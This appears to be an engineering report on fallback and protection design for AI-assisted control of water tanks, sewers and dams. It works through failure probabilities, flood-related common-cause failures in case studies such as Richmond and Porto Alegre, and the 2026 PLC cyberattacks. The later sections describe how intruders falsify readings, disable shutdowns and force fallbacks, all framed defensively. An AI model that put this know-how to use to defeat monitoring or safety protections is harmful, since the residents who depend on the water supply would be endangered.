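Automatic self-tests can make up for missed visits only if they find nearly all the dangerous faults. If a self-test immediately finds 60 per cent of the float switch's dangerous faults, λ falls from 0.01 to 0.004, and the average probability of failure on demand over ten years without a manual test is 0.02. The self-test has to find 90 per cent to match the 0.005 that yearly visits provide.

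Even then, somebody has to make the repairs. If the town takes a year to act on each alarm, the float switch is known to be out of order, on average, about 0.9 per cent of the time. This brings the total to 0.014, nearly three times the figure for yearly tests with prompt repairs.

For the example tank, the PLC could run a nearly complete test by letting the water lift the float. When the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour, the level rises by 0.3 m an hour with the pump on, so it takes 40 minutes to go from 4.7 to 4.9 m. If the pump is still running when the gauge shows 4.92 m, the PLC stops it and reports a fault, and the overflow pipe carries away any excess. This tests the float, the wiring and the contactor together, and also the float's height, provided the gauge is right. At Taum Sauk, contractors checked the probes in February 2005 by lowering them into the water. The probes worked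 but hung too high, so they would have passed that test on the day before the dam failed.

### Alarms on rising effort

A worn pump can still keep the water level normal, so the utility should also monitor how long the pump takes to deliver a fixed volume. A new pump delivers 1,000 cubic metres in 6.25 hours. An alarm set 10 per cent above this, at just under 6.9 hours, would sound when output had fallen to about 145 cubic metres an hour. If output falls by 5 cubic metres an hour each year, the alarm will sound after about three years, roughly five years before output drops to the present peak demand of 120 cubic metres an hour. That should give the council enough time to find the money, even if it acts slowly.

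The alarm has to compare the pump's current output with its output when new. Output changes by less than half a per cent a month, so an alarm that compared each month with the one before would never sound. If the flow meter drifts low, a sound pump looks worn and is inspected unnecessarily, and if it drifts high, real wear is hidden. Timing how fast the pump raises the water level when demand is low is a separate check. At Taum Sauk, both pumps together normally raised the water by a foot in six to eight minutes, and an alarm based on that figure would have sounded several times in the last days before the reservoir failed.

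### Fallback rules that need no updates

A fallback controller made of float switches needs no retraining, licence or internet connection, but its settings can still go out of date. The 4.9 m stop level depends only on the size of the tank and the pump's maximum output, so growing demand does not affect it, but the start level depends on demand. Starting the pump at 2 m, as the PLC does when it loses its link to the control centre, leaves enough water to meet demand of up to 360 cubic metres an hour during a half-hour restart. The supervisor's threshold of 1.4 m makes more of the tank available but needs a review every few years.

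Replacing equipment can also invalidate old settings. AmerenUE fitted new pump wheels at Taum Sauk in 1999 that raised the flow from each pump by more than a fifth. A similar change at the example tank would shorten every time limit that assumes 160 cubic metres an hour. Heights need an occasional survey too, because the painted scale at Taum Sauk had sunk about 30 cm with the wall it was attached to.

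### Tying the AI's authority to inspections

All these measures leave a town free to postpone a repair indefinitely while the AI controller goes on running close to the limits. One remedy would be for the supervisor to record when staff last tested each protective device, and to narrow the AI controller's range as the next test falls overdue. This is a proposal, and no water utility appears to have published such a rule. For the float switch in the example tank, it might look like this:

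| Time since last full test | Range for the AI controller |
|---|---|
| Up to 12 months | 1.4 to 4.7 m |
| 12 to 18 months | 1.8 to 4.3 m |
| 18 to 24 months | 2.0 to 3.9 m |
| More than 24 months | None. The PLC starts the pump at 2 m and stops it at 4 m, and the AI only advises |

When the float may not work, lowering the tank's maximum water level gives an operator time to stop a pump that is stuck on. If the pump sticks on at 4.7 m, the tank can overflow in as little as 22 minutes, and only the float can stop the pump in time. At 3.9 m, the overflow takes at least 82 minutes, so an operator who needs 80 minutes can just get there. The lower limit also shrinks the tank's operating range, which reduces the town's savings on electricity and gives the treasurer a reason to pay for the inspection.

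AmerenUE's 60 cm reduction at Taum Sauk was a rough version of this rule, but it stayed fixed while the error grew. If AmerenUE had lowered the pumps' shutoff levels by a further 30 cm for each month without a repair, the last pump would have stopped with the water about 25 cm below the wall's lowest point. The 30 cm figure is chosen with hindsight, though, and 10 cm a month would have been too little.

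The response has to suit the device that is overdue for maintenance. If nobody has checked the level gauge, handing control to the PLC helps little, because the PLC uses the same gauge. Staff then need to read the level by eye until they have checked the gauge. In a sewer, where pumping ahead of the rain prevents floods, the supervisor should apply new restrictions only in dry weather.

If an operator can reset the clock by ticking a box, someone will eventually tick it without doing the test. At Taum Sauk, employees ticked inspection sheets to confirm that the level monitoring was working. The supervisor should therefore reset the clock only when its own records show that the level rose to the float and the pump stopped.

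### Towns that cannot keep up

A town that cannot maintain its pumps will probably not maintain monitors for them either. Each added sensor is another device that can fail unnoticed, and a rule that depends on inspections is of little use if inspections have stopped. This objection to extra monitoring is largely right, and it favours a few simple checks that use what the town already has.

Seo, Eisenberg and Huang (2026), in *Markov Decision Process Approximation Methods for Water Distribution Network Inspection and Maintenance*, simulated the network that links St. Thomas and St. John in the US Virgin Islands, where the utility has no sensors on its buried pipes. Their method uses only whether the water in each tank is above a set level and whether it is rising, falling or steady, which a person can check by looking. Some combinations of these tank conditions occurred only when a particular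 pipe had failed, so observing the tanks could partly replace the missing sensors.

Stored water delays the signs of a pipe break, and what happens next can differ greatly between two tanks at the same level, depending on how long ago the pipe failed. Seo and colleagues assume that a pipe's chance of failing does not depend on its age, which leaves out much of what happens when maintenance lapses.

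A single tank needs at least a level scale that anyone can read, an overflow pipe that discharges where the neighbours will see it, and one visit a year to test the float. A town that can't manage the visit would do better without an AI controller, whose savings may be modest anyway. It could instead use a simple rule that fills the tank to the float every night. This keeps the float in use, and if the float sticks, the overflow pipe will be running by morning.

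## When a flood disables the controller and its backups together

A town that tests every float switch and battery on time can still lose them all at once if they share a basement that floods. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several parts that should back each other up. Water utilities are especially exposed because their pumps tend to stand at the lowest point of a site, and because the backups are often meant for use in a flood.

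### The beta-factor model

Suppose a sewage station has two standby pumps, either of which can handle the inflow alone. Each develops hidden failures at a rate λ of 0.01 a year, and staff test both once a year, so each pump has an average probability of failure on demand of 0.005, like the float switch. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that both have failed *t* years after a test is about (λ*t*)². The average over the interval T between tests is

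(λT)² ÷ 3 = 0.01² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000.

Few pairs are that independent. In the beta-factor model, a share β of each pump's failures comes from causes that strike both pumps, such as a lost power supply or a design fault, and the rest strike one pump only. The chance that neither pump works is then roughly

((1 − β)λT)² ÷ 3 + βλT ÷ 2

With β = 0.1, separate failures contribute 0.00003 and shared ones 0.0005, so the pair fails about 5 times in 10,000.

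| β | Chance that neither pump works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 0.02 | 1 in 7,600 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 400 |
| 1 | 1 in 200, the same as for one pump |

A third identical pump would hardly help. With β = 0.1, it lowers the chance of total failure from 0.00053 to 0.00050, whereas halving β for the original pair lowers it to 0.00028. It is therefore usually better to spend money separating two pumps than buying a third.

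Even β = 0.1 is far too low for a flood, because it is an average over all kinds of failure in all weather. Suppose the river enters the pump room once in 50 years, and the station also needs its standby pumps on 100 dry days in that time. On average, the pair fails 0.05 times on the dry days and once in the flood, so the flood accounts for 95 per cent of the expected failures. Adding a third pump in the same room would prevent almost none of these failures, but raising one of the two pumps above the flood level and giving it its own power supply would prevent nearly all of them. The same reasoning applies to an AI controller, its supervisor and its fallback controller if all three run in one cabinet.

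### What stops working in a flood

| Loss | What stops or becomes unreliable | What can still work |
|---|---|---|
| Mains power | Electric pumps and gates, and later anything on batteries | Diesel pumps, overflow weirs, float-operated gates |
| Communications | An AI controller at the control centre, remote alarms | The PLC's own level rules |
| Road access | Repairs, fuel deliveries, readings by eye | Automatic equipment with enough fuel on site |
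| Dry equipment rooms | PLCs, switchgear, motors, batteries | Equipment above the water, overflow weirs, float-operated gates |
| Sensor readings within range | Optimisation, water balances, estimated levels | Float switches, simple level rules |
| Conditions like the training data | Learned controllers and estimators | Level rules, up to the capacity of the pumps |

The ladder of degraded modes for the example tank depends on the equipment for the next mode down still working, but a flood can disable the equipment for several modes at once. A PLC with a charged battery and correct level rules cannot move water if the pump has no power. If the road is under water, a mode meant to last "until the next daily visit" has no clear time limit. A pumping timetable is little use in a storm sewer, because the rain determines the inflow.

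A gauge that measures up to 5 m will keep showing 5 m when the river is at 6 m. A rule that runs every pump when the river is above 3 m still gives the right command. But a check that treats a constant signal as a fault would reject the reading, and the PLC might then drop to a mode that pumps less. The PLC should instead treat a reading at the top of the gauge's range as a minimum river level.

### Richmond, January 2025

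Richmond, the capital of Virginia, lost its water supply for days after an 80-minute power cut. Water from the treatment plant itself did the damage. The engineering firm SEH investigated for the state and reported its findings in *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025). Water runs by gravity through the plant's filters into an underground tank, and pumps lift it out again. The pumps and their motors stand in a basement beside the tank, lower than the water in the filters. If the pumps stop while the filters' outlet valves are open, the tank overflows into the basement in less than three minutes.

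At 5.45 on the morning of 6 January, snow and ice cut the overhead power line. An underground line still had power, and the plant could have been using both. But for more than 20 years its managers had saved money by running the plant on one line in winter, with an automatic switch to connect the other if needed. That switch failed, and so did everything behind it:

| Backup | Time needed | Why it failed |
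|---|---|---|
| Switch to the underground line | Automatic | Burned-out coil and blown fuse |
| Batteries to close the outlet valves | More than a minute | Worn out, and flat in less than a minute |
| Diesel generators | 15 to 45 minutes | Only an electrician could start them, and none was on site |
| Closing the outlet valves by hand | Not feasible | The valves are at the lowest level, which floods first |
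| Closing the filters' inlet gates by hand | At least 30 minutes | Too slow, and the filters were still full of water |
| Portable pumps | Slow to start | Could remove about a twelfth of the inflow |

The batteries that should have closed the valves also powered the PLCs that reported the valves' positions. When the batteries ran flat, the operators lost both the protection and their way of seeing that it had failed. They followed the emergency manual, which had instructions to start the portable pumps but none about the valves. Within ten minutes, the water in the basement was 1.8 m deep.

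An electrician restored power at 7.05, but by then the equipment was under water. The plant took 66 hours to return to full flow, and residents had to boil their water until 11 January. Half of the city's main reservoir was empty for roof repairs, which reduced the city's supply by 13 or 14 hours.

The investigators disagree somewhat about the cause. The City of Richmond (2025), summarising a separate inquiry, emphasises the single power line and the failed switch. SEH mainly blames the untested batteries, which were on no maintenance schedule although battery trouble had apparently flooded the basement in 2021 and 2022. The Virginia Department of Health blames both, and adds that the generators were connected to the same switchgear as the failed switch. It also criticises the absence of an electrician, but SEH estimates that an electrician on site would still have needed about 50 minutes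 to restore power. SEH's emphasis seems right, because a second power line helps only in a power cut, while valves that close reliably protect the basement whatever stops the pumps.

The plant now uses both lines all year and has new batteries. SEH also recommends testing the batteries every six months, making the generators start automatically and moving the motors above ground. The city has proposed moving some electrical equipment but leaving the pumps and motors in the basement, where another overflow could still reach them.

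No AI controller was involved. The operators ran most of the plant by hand, which is partly why SEH recommends more automation. An AI controller would have lost its data in the same minute as the operators did, and it could not have closed a valve that had no power.

### Porto Alegre, May 2024

Low-lying parts of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, depend on 68 km of dykes, 14 floodgates and 23 pumping stations that lift rainwater out of the city when Lake Guaíba is high. In May 2024 the lake rose to 5.35 m, and 20 of the 23 stations failed, according to RVO's *Final Report Porto Alegre, Brazil* (2024). The report comes from an advisory mission that RVO, the Dutch enterprise agency, sent at the city's request, not from a formal inquiry. Almeida (2024), in *Rio Grande do Sul*, cites the city authorities' count of 19 stations shut down by flooding or power cuts.

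The dykes were designed for a water level of 6 m, but some had sunk or were too low, and several gates leaked or bent. Water rising inside the city reached the pumps' electrical and automatic controls. Staff had to cut the power to prevent short circuits, and on 4 May they switched off almost all the stations as a precaution. The stations had no generators. Many of the pumps apparently also lacked check valves, which stop water flowing backwards, so water could return through a stopped pump and make the flooding worse.

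Spreading twenty-three stations across the city provided little redundancy because the same water could reach the controls of nearly all of them. The flood also disabled much of the river and rain gauge network, so the forecasting models ran short of data when the city most needed forecasts. No AI controller contributed to the disaster, but one would have had the same problem.

RVO recommends that the city own enough mobile pumps to replace two stations, have more on call, choose sites for them in advance and train staff to use them. Two stations of average size pump about 15 cubic metres a second, a tenth of what the 20 failed stations could pump. Mobile pumps can therefore cover a few breakdowns, but not another flood that reaches most of the controls. According to Brasil de Fato, the Dutch experts also recommended a more basic change, placing the pump houses higher than the dykes. By August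 2026 the city had contracted 2.3 billion reais of work on its flood defences, including the pumping stations, according to Prefeitura de Porto Alegre (2026).

### The Tous dam, 1982

The Tous dam in eastern Spain was an earth and rock dam with three spillway gates that needed electricity to open. According to the case study *Tous Dam (Spain, 1982)*, a storm dropped about 560 mm of rain in 24 hours, roughly a normal year's worth, and cut the grid supply early on. By the time the engineer arrived at nine in the morning, the only working generator was submerged and water was pouring over the closed gates, but the lake was still almost 11 m below the top of the dam.

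The engineer asked for another generator. Floodwater blocked the road, so the generator did not arrive until about two in the afternoon, four and a half hours after the request and too late to help. Between nine and half past four, the lake rose by an average of 1.3 m an hour. At six, the engineer falsely reported that the dam had failed, to force the authorities to evacuate the village below. The dam failed about an hour later, and eight people died.

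The dam might have failed even with working gates, because the inflow peaked at up to 9,900 cubic metres a second and the spillway could pass only about 7,100 with every gate open. Opening the gates in the morning would have left more room for the peak, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough. The engineers who rebuilt the dam avoided the problem by giving it a much larger reservoir and a spillway without gates, designed for the largest flood considered possible there.

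### Devices that need no power

An overflow weir is a fixed wall or sill that lets water out once the level rises above it. The flow grows quickly with the depth of water over the sill:

flow ≈ 1.8 × length × depth^1.5

with lengths in metres and flow in cubic metres a second. If the depth doubles, the flow increases 2.8 times, whereas the flow under a gate with a fixed opening increases only 1.4 times. Take the 2-square-kilometre lake from the earlier example, with 200 cubic metres a second more coming in than going out. A weir about 110 m long could pass that excess at a depth of 1 m. If the sill were 1.5 m below the top of the dam, the lake would stop rising half a metre short of the top, with no sensor, software or electricity.

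With the weir, the lake can no longer store water above the sill for long, which here means losing 3 million cubic metres of storage. A float-operated gate sacrifices less storage. As the water rises, it lifts a float whose lever or chain opens the gate. A float with an area of 2 square metres, pushed half a metre deeper than normal, pulls upwards with about a tonne of force. But rust or a tree trunk can jam the mechanism, and nobody may notice until the next flood. A float gate therefore needs regular tests, while a weir mostly needs clearing.

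At Richmond, the tank lies about 4.5 m below ground behind a flood wall, so an overflow pipe would have almost nowhere to discharge. SEH warns against simply sealing the openings between the tank and the basement, because the water could then push up on a 20 cm concrete slab with the pressure of a column up to 4 m high, and perhaps break it. Valves closed by a spring when the power fails would need no batteries, but even a brief power cut would interrupt production.

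Equipment that needs power should stand above the highest credible water level, including the level after a dyke or pipe fails. Its backup supply should enter by a different route from the main supply and connect to a separate switchboard. Backup generators need enough fuel to last until the road reopens. A generator that burns 20 litres an hour needs 1,440 litres for three days, but floods can last much longer. At Porto Alegre, the lake took about a month to return to its earlier level.

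### Storm mode

Many of these failures would do less harm if the system were already in a good position when they happened. A storm mode is a degraded mode that the utility enters beforehand, while the power, communication links and roads still work.

Storm mode fills the example tank to 4.7 m, which is enough for more than 12 hours at average demand. Before the switch, an AI controller waiting for cheap electricity may have let the level fall to 1.4 m. If the power failed then, the tank would have 80 cubic metres above the minimum, enough for 80 minutes. Filling it from 1.4 m takes 6.6 hours at average demand, so the utility should switch to storm mode at least seven hours before the storm arrives. If the storm misses the town, the utility will only have paid more for some of its electricity.

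A sewer system should do the opposite and empty its wells and storage tanks. A dam operator can lower the lake. Lowering the 2-square-kilometre lake by half a metre makes room for 1 million cubic metres, which delays the rise by 83 minutes at an excess inflow of 200 cubic metres a second. But a false alarm then does more harm, because the town may be short of water in the summer if no rain comes.

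An official warning or a river gauge above a marked level should each be enough to trigger storm mode, whatever the AI controller forecasts. Losing the forecast in unsettled weather should also trigger it, since the storm may have caused the loss. When storm mode starts, the control centre should send the PLCs all the settings they will need, so that the sites keep operating the same way if the link later fails.

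Storm mode also covers people and equipment. Before the Richmond storm, the governor and the mayor declared an emergency, and staff topped up the fuel and serviced the portable pumps. But they left the plant on one power line, with no electrician on the night shift. A written storm mode that began with "connect both power lines" would probably have prevented the crisis.

### A release rule for a dam that has lost its forecast

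A dam operator who loses the forecast or the AI controller can still work from the lake level. The PLC can estimate the inflow from how fast the lake is rising:

inflow = release + lake area × rate of rise

For the example lake, a rise of 10 cm in 1,000 seconds means that inflow exceeds outflow by 200 cubic metres a second. A simple rule could set a mark 1.8 m below the top of the dam and release another 25 cubic metres a second for every 10 cm the lake rises above it. With the same excess inflow, the gates would first open further 17 minutes after the lake reached the mark, and later steps would come further apart as the rise slowed. The lake would settle 1 m below the top after about six hours. Without the rule, it would reach the top in about five hours.

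While the lake is rising, the dam releases less water than the river brings in, so the rule does not make the flood downstream worse than it would have been without a dam. But the dam releases water sooner than it might with a good forecast, and it may release some that an AI controller could have held back until a downstream peak had passed. The sequence must also follow the ranking of harms the authorities agreed beforehand. The gates need power, so the weir should be able to carry the flow if they stay shut.

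### Learned control in extreme rain

The best argument for keeping an AI controller running in a storm is how much it can reduce street flooding. Tian and colleagues simulated ten storms, and about four and a half times as much water escaped under the stations' water-level rules as under the language-model agents.

Suppose that when such a controller fails in a storm, three times as much water escapes as under the level rules. By a rough calculation, it still does better than the rules on average as long as it fails in fewer than 28 per cent of storms. If ten times as much water escapes, the limit is 8 per cent. A supervisor that hands over to the rules in time reduces the amount that escapes in a failure, so the controller can fail more often and still do better than the rules.

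Ten storms are too few to estimate the failure rate, especially in extreme storms. Even if each had been the largest of its year, the chance that they included a hundred-year storm would be only about one in ten. RVO estimates that the rain behind the Porto Alegre flood was rarer than a hundred-year event. The benefit also depends on the pumps having power, and when most stations are under water, even good software has little left to coordinate.

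Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue for caution on more general grounds, though they report no experiments. They say AI systems cope with variation that resembles their data, but in a cascade of failures may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They want people to set the goals and limits in a crisis, and the AI to work only within them. They accept that stress and too much information also impair human judgement, and they allow full automation where people are too slow to act. Richmond fits that exception well, since nobody could have made a considered decision in three minutes.

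Timing reduces the conflict between the two views. Tian and colleagues' agents did better largely because they started the pumps before the rain. Once the inflow exceeds what a station can pump, the AI controller and the level rules will usually both run every pump at full speed. An AI controller is therefore most useful in the hours before the peak, when the links still work and mistakes are easier to correct. The exception is a chain of stations, where one station pumping at full speed can flood the next, so coordination remains useful as long as the link works and the readings are reliable.

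A single tank or isolated pumping station gains little from AI in a flood and should switch to fixed storm settings as soon as the warning arrives. In a connected sewer network, the AI controller can keep operating within tighter limits, and heavy rain alone is not a reason to switch it off. Each site should switch to its own water-level rules when it loses its link to the controller, when its gauges can no longer be trusted, or when water reaches a float switch on the equipment-room floor. It should stay on those rules until the flood has passed and someone has inspected the site, because equipment that has been wet may work for an hour and then fail.

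## When someone interferes on purpose

Engineers can work out beforehand which equipment a flood will reach and disable, but someone who breaks into a control system can choose what to disable and when, and may be able to keep the displays looking normal. A fallback that copes well with broken gauges and lost radio links can therefore still fail against an intruder.

### How an attack differs from a fault

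A pump can break down at any tank level, but an intruder can wait for a level that leaves little time to respond. If the pump in the example tank sticks on at 3 m, the tank takes at least two and a half hours to overflow. If an intruder waits until the AI controller has used cheap night-time electricity to fill the tank to 4.7 m, and then keeps the pump running, the tank can overflow in as little as 22 minutes. Stopping the pump at 3 m during the morning peak leaves more than three hours before the tank reaches its minimum level, while stopping it at 1.4 m leaves 40 minutes. To prepare for an intruder, the utility should calculate its response time from the top and bottom of the AI controller's range.

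An intruder also invalidates the usual way of combining failure probabilities. Suppose the supervisor fails 1 in 100 times it should act, and the float switch at 4.9 m fails 1 in 200 times. If the failures are independent, both fail 1 in 20,000 times. An intruder who disables the supervisor leaves only the float, so the figure becomes 1 in 200. If the stop at 4.9 m is a line in the PLC's program instead of a float, the same intruder may be able to delete that too, and then nothing stops the pump. The beta-factor model, which estimates shared failures from accidents, is little help here because an intruder searches for a weakness that several layers share.

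An attacker can target the fallback controller first. If the fallback runs only twice a year, a change to its settings may go unnoticed for months. This is a hidden failure, like a seized float, but someone caused it deliberately and may know when the town will need the fallback.

### Loss of view, loss of control and false view

In a loss of view, operators can no longer see what the equipment is doing, though the PLC may still be running it properly. In a loss of control, the equipment stops following the operators' commands or follows someone else's. In a false view, readings keep arriving but they are wrong.

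Suppose the example tank is at 3 m and the town draws 60 cubic metres an hour. If the control centre loses its view of the tank, the heartbeat stops and an alarm sounds within five minutes, while the PLC keeps the level between 2 and 4 m until someone visits. If the centre loses control and the pump runs constantly, operators can watch the level climb, and the high-level alarm sounds at 4.8 m. If an intruder also holds the reading at 3 m, the tank reaches its overflow level after four hours, and no alarm that depends on that reading sounds.

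A utility can measure how long it takes to notice a blank screen or a pump that ignores commands, and can check that the response is fast enough. But when the screen shows false readings, there is no upper limit on how long detection can take, and the utility may find out only when a neighbour reports water running down the hill.

A supervisor that relies on the false reading may cause the damage itself. If the reading shows 1.3 m when the true level is 4.5 m, the supervisor hands over to the fallback controller, which runs the pump to refill the tank. The supervisor and the fallback have both worked as designed, but the tank overflows an hour later unless the float stops the pump.

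Human operators are in much the same position. An operator with a blank screen knows that something is wrong and can send someone to look, but one who sees normal readings has no reason to. The operators at Taum Sauk were misled in this way by accident. Once operators discover that one reading is false, they also have to doubt the others.

### The attacks of July 2026

The largest known series of attacks on American water systems mainly caused loss of view and loss of control. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice of 30 July, describes incidents at utilities in at least seven states since 27 July. Intruders locked operators out of internet-facing PLCs and cut the PLCs off from their monitoring systems. Some utilities lost water pressure and some had flooding.

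The notice names small conventional PLCs made by Rockwell Automation. Neither it nor the other official documents mention an AI controller, so any lesson for AI controllers has to be inferred from conventional ones.

On the same day, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reported that the attacks had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations". Clayton County, near Atlanta, briefly told residents to boil their water after a pumping station failed overnight, according to WNYC's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. In Plymouth, Minnesota, officials found compromised PLCs at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*.

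Unnamed sources later put the number of affected states at a dozen or more (CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems*). In August, CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers had targeted during July (SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, 2026). The first figure counts states, while the second counts targeted systems, which were not necessarily damaged. Cynthia Kaiser, formerly of the FBI, says very few cases involved disruption (PBS's *What we know about the cyberattacks on water systems in 7 states*).

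The FBI and EPA list four factors that determined how badly the attack affected a utility: whether the PLC controlled equipment or only monitored it, which of the two models it was, what function it supported, and whether staff could switch to manual operation. All four depended on choices that utilities and their contractors made before the attack. Crews in several Minnesota towns limited the damage by operating equipment by hand.

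The public documents do not fully explain the lost pressure and the flooding. *NO EXPLOIT REQUIRED*, by the pseudonymous blogger cyberwarrior76, points out that a PLC normally keeps running its program even when it has lost its link and its operators are locked out. The blogger suggests that the intruders may have stopped or altered the program, or that the pumps may have depended on the link and stopped when they lost it. At least one organisation told the FBI that it had found unexpected changes at several sites, which is some evidence for altered programs.

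The blogger thinks several pumping stations in Georgia most likely failed at about the same time because they depended on the link. This is one writer's inference, but it is plausible. If it is right, an ordinary radio failure would have stopped the same pumps, and disconnecting them from the internet won't fix that. They need local rules based on water level, like the ones the example tank's PLC uses when it loses contact with the control centre.

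### The July advisory on disabled safety functions

A separate official warning, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA and partner agencies, 2026), covers attacks on water, energy and local government. It was first published in April and updated on 22 July, five days before these incidents began. At one victim, intruders left the PLC's ordinary functions in place but added instructions that overrode the ones keeping the process within safe limits. The advisory does not give the victim's sector, so the victim may not have been a water utility.

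The advisory also reports that changes to PLC programs disabled shutdowns and alarms, which let systems enter unsafe conditions without warning the operators. It does not explicitly say whether this happened at the same victim. It also reports that intruders manipulated the data on operators' screens.

These findings are more worrying for fallback design than a locked PLC is, because if the normal functions still work, the plant can run for weeks without anyone noticing that its protection has gone. Any limit that exists only in the PLC's program can be changed in the same way, including the supervisor's thresholds if they are stored there.

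### Who was responsible

The FBI, CISA and partner agencies attribute the activity described in their advisory to a group affiliated with Iran. In their notice about the incidents from 27 July, the FBI and EPA do not name an attacker. US intelligence agencies assessed within days that Iran was probably behind the attack in Minnesota, several officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Officials cautioned that the assessment was preliminary and that the attackers might be posing as Iranians, though former intelligence officials thought this unlikely (Volz and Londoño, 2026, *US Sees Iran Likely Behind Cyberattack on 30+ Minnesota Water Systems*). President Trump publicly doubted that Iran was involved and blamed Minnesota, according to Tom's Hardware (*Iran suspected of conducting cyberattacks on US water suppliers in 45 municipalities*).

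CyberAv3ngers, a group that US agencies link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, claimed responsibility. In August, *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged Iran the likely culprit but noted that the US government had not confirmed it. CSIS adds that Iranian groups sometimes exaggerate their attacks, and that Iran's leaders may not have ordered this one. cyberwarrior76 argues that the July incidents share only their sector and timing with the activity in the advisory, since the devices and the means of access differed.

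Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting*, published by a security firm on 30 November 2026, describes a sustained campaign by the group CyberAv3ngers against water, wastewater and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. It finds that the group has moved from defacing screens to manipulating safety controls. The advisory's findings therefore look less like an isolated case, whoever carried out the July attacks.

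### When one false reading defeats two protections

Utilities often count automatic protection and human operators as two separate layers. The argument that an intruder can defeat both at once has four premises:

1. The automatic protection acts on the readings it receives.
2. Operators at a control centre act on the readings on their screens.
3. Both sets of readings come from the same gauge through the same PLC.
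4. An intruder can falsify the readings before they reach either the protection or the screens.

If all four are true, one falsification defeats both layers. More software that uses the same readings does not help. In the example tank, the AI controller, the supervisor, the fallback controller and the operators would all rely on a false level reading of 3 m. Three gauges give no extra protection if the intruder can change all three values inside the PLC, because the median is then false too.

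The fourth premise depends on where the intruder gets in. If the false values appear only on the screens, the PLC still has the true level and can stop the pump. If they appear inside the PLC, everything that takes its data from the PLC gets false values too.

False readings are also hard to keep consistent. If an intruder freezes the level reading at 3 m while the flow meters show water pouring in, a water-balance check will detect the mismatch. *CISA Updates Iranian-Affiliated PLC Targeting Advisory* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, recommends checking whether inputs are plausible, which seems worth doing because it costs little. However, an intruder who controls the PLC may be able to falsify the flows as well, or switch off the check. The check is stronger if it runs on a separate computer and uses at least one meter that doesn't report through the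 same PLC.

Utilities can more reliably make one of the first three premises false. A float switch wired to the pump's power supply responds to the water itself, so the first premise doesn't apply to it. A person standing beside the tank can check the water without the screen, and a second gauge with its own display and alarm line means the readings no longer share a source. The pump, pipe and power supply are still shared, but the protections don't have to be completely independent. For each serious harm, the town needs at least one protection that still works when every program and transmitted reading is wrong.

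### Protections that an intruder cannot reprogram

A local gauge, such as a painted scale or a pointer on a float, shows the true level to anyone who visits. It is too slow to prevent an overflow by itself, because with weekly visits a false reading could last seven days, while the tank can overflow in hours. It is mainly useful when staff suspect the screen is wrong, because they can check the level without relying on any electronics.

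Hard-wired limits work without anyone visiting the site. In the example tank, the float at 4.9 m can be wired in series with the PLC's output, so it can always cut the pump's power. A second float at 1.4 m can be wired in parallel to start the pump even if the PLC commands it to stop. If demand is at most 120 cubic metres an hour and the pump takes 30 minutes to restart, the level then falls no lower than 1.1 m. An intruder who controlled all the software could still waste electricity and leave little water in reserve, but could not overflow or empty the tank as long as the floats, pump and power supply worked.

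The FBI, CISA and partner agencies recommend setting the physical mode switch, on PLCs that have one, to "run", which blocks remote changes to the program. Staff should check the program first, because the switch also locks in any malicious change already made. An AI controller that only sends set-points can work with the switch in this position. But the switch doesn't stop the controller, or anyone impersonating it, from sending a harmful set-point, and it doesn't correct false readings.

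Staff also need a known-good copy of the program, stored offline, so that they can compare it with the running one and restore it. The copy has to be current, because restoring a program saved before the town fitted a stronger pump would bring back the old time limits. For an AI controller, the copy should include the model, the supervisor's thresholds and the fallback set-points. If the controller keeps learning during operation, the utility would have to save and test a new version at intervals, and accept that restoring one loses whatever the controller has learned since.

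The US Department of Energy promotes a broader approach called Cyber-Informed Engineering, for which it published a national strategy in 2022. Engineers start from the consequences they can't accept, assume that an intruder could misuse any digital device, and look for physical changes that would prevent the harm or reduce it. For the example town, the result might look like this:

| Harm | Misuse of the software | Physical limit | Remaining weakness |
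|---|---|---|---|
| Tank overflows | Pump always on | Float at 4.9 m cuts the power | Float may seize |
| Tank runs dry | Pump always off | Float at 1.4 m starts the pump | Power cut, or polluted source water |
| Too much chlorine | Doser at its maximum | A doser too small to do harm at full flow | Low flow |
| No chlorine | Doser off | A separate chlorine meter closes the outlet | Tank eventually empties |
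| Pump burns out | Too many starts | A timer relay allows six starts an hour | Slower restart |

The size of the dosing pump sets the chlorine limit. The example works needs 160 grams of chlorine an hour at full flow. A pump that can deliver at most 480 grams an hour cannot raise the dose above 3 milligrams a litre at that flow, which is below the US limit of 4. At 40 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could reach 12 milligrams a litre, so a flow switch would have to stop both the doser and the outflow when the flow is low. Such an attack is plausible, since CSIS lists a 2020 attempt to raise chlorine levels in Israeli water.

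Physical limits need testing like any other standby equipment, and they can be wrong in unusual conditions. If the river is polluted, the float at 1.4 m will still start the pump and send dirty water into the tank, so staff need a switch on site that isolates the pump. Anyone who reaches that switch can stop the town's supply, so it belongs behind a lock. The risk seems worth accepting, because an intruder has to travel to each site instead of reaching dozens over the internet.

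### Forcing the fallback

If running on the fallback is expensive or harmful, an intruder may only need to make the supervisor switch to it. EPA had warned that some earlier attacks on water systems forced a temporary return to manual operation, and in July 2026 CISA reported the same effect lasting longer. None of these cases involved an AI supervisor, but one that hands over whenever a reading looks doubtful would give an intruder another way to force manual operation.

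Staff time can be the main burden. Suppose that 16 sites, the number compromised in Plymouth, each need a two-hour visit every day until someone has checked and restored them. The visits would take 32 hours a day, enough to fill four eight-hour shifts.

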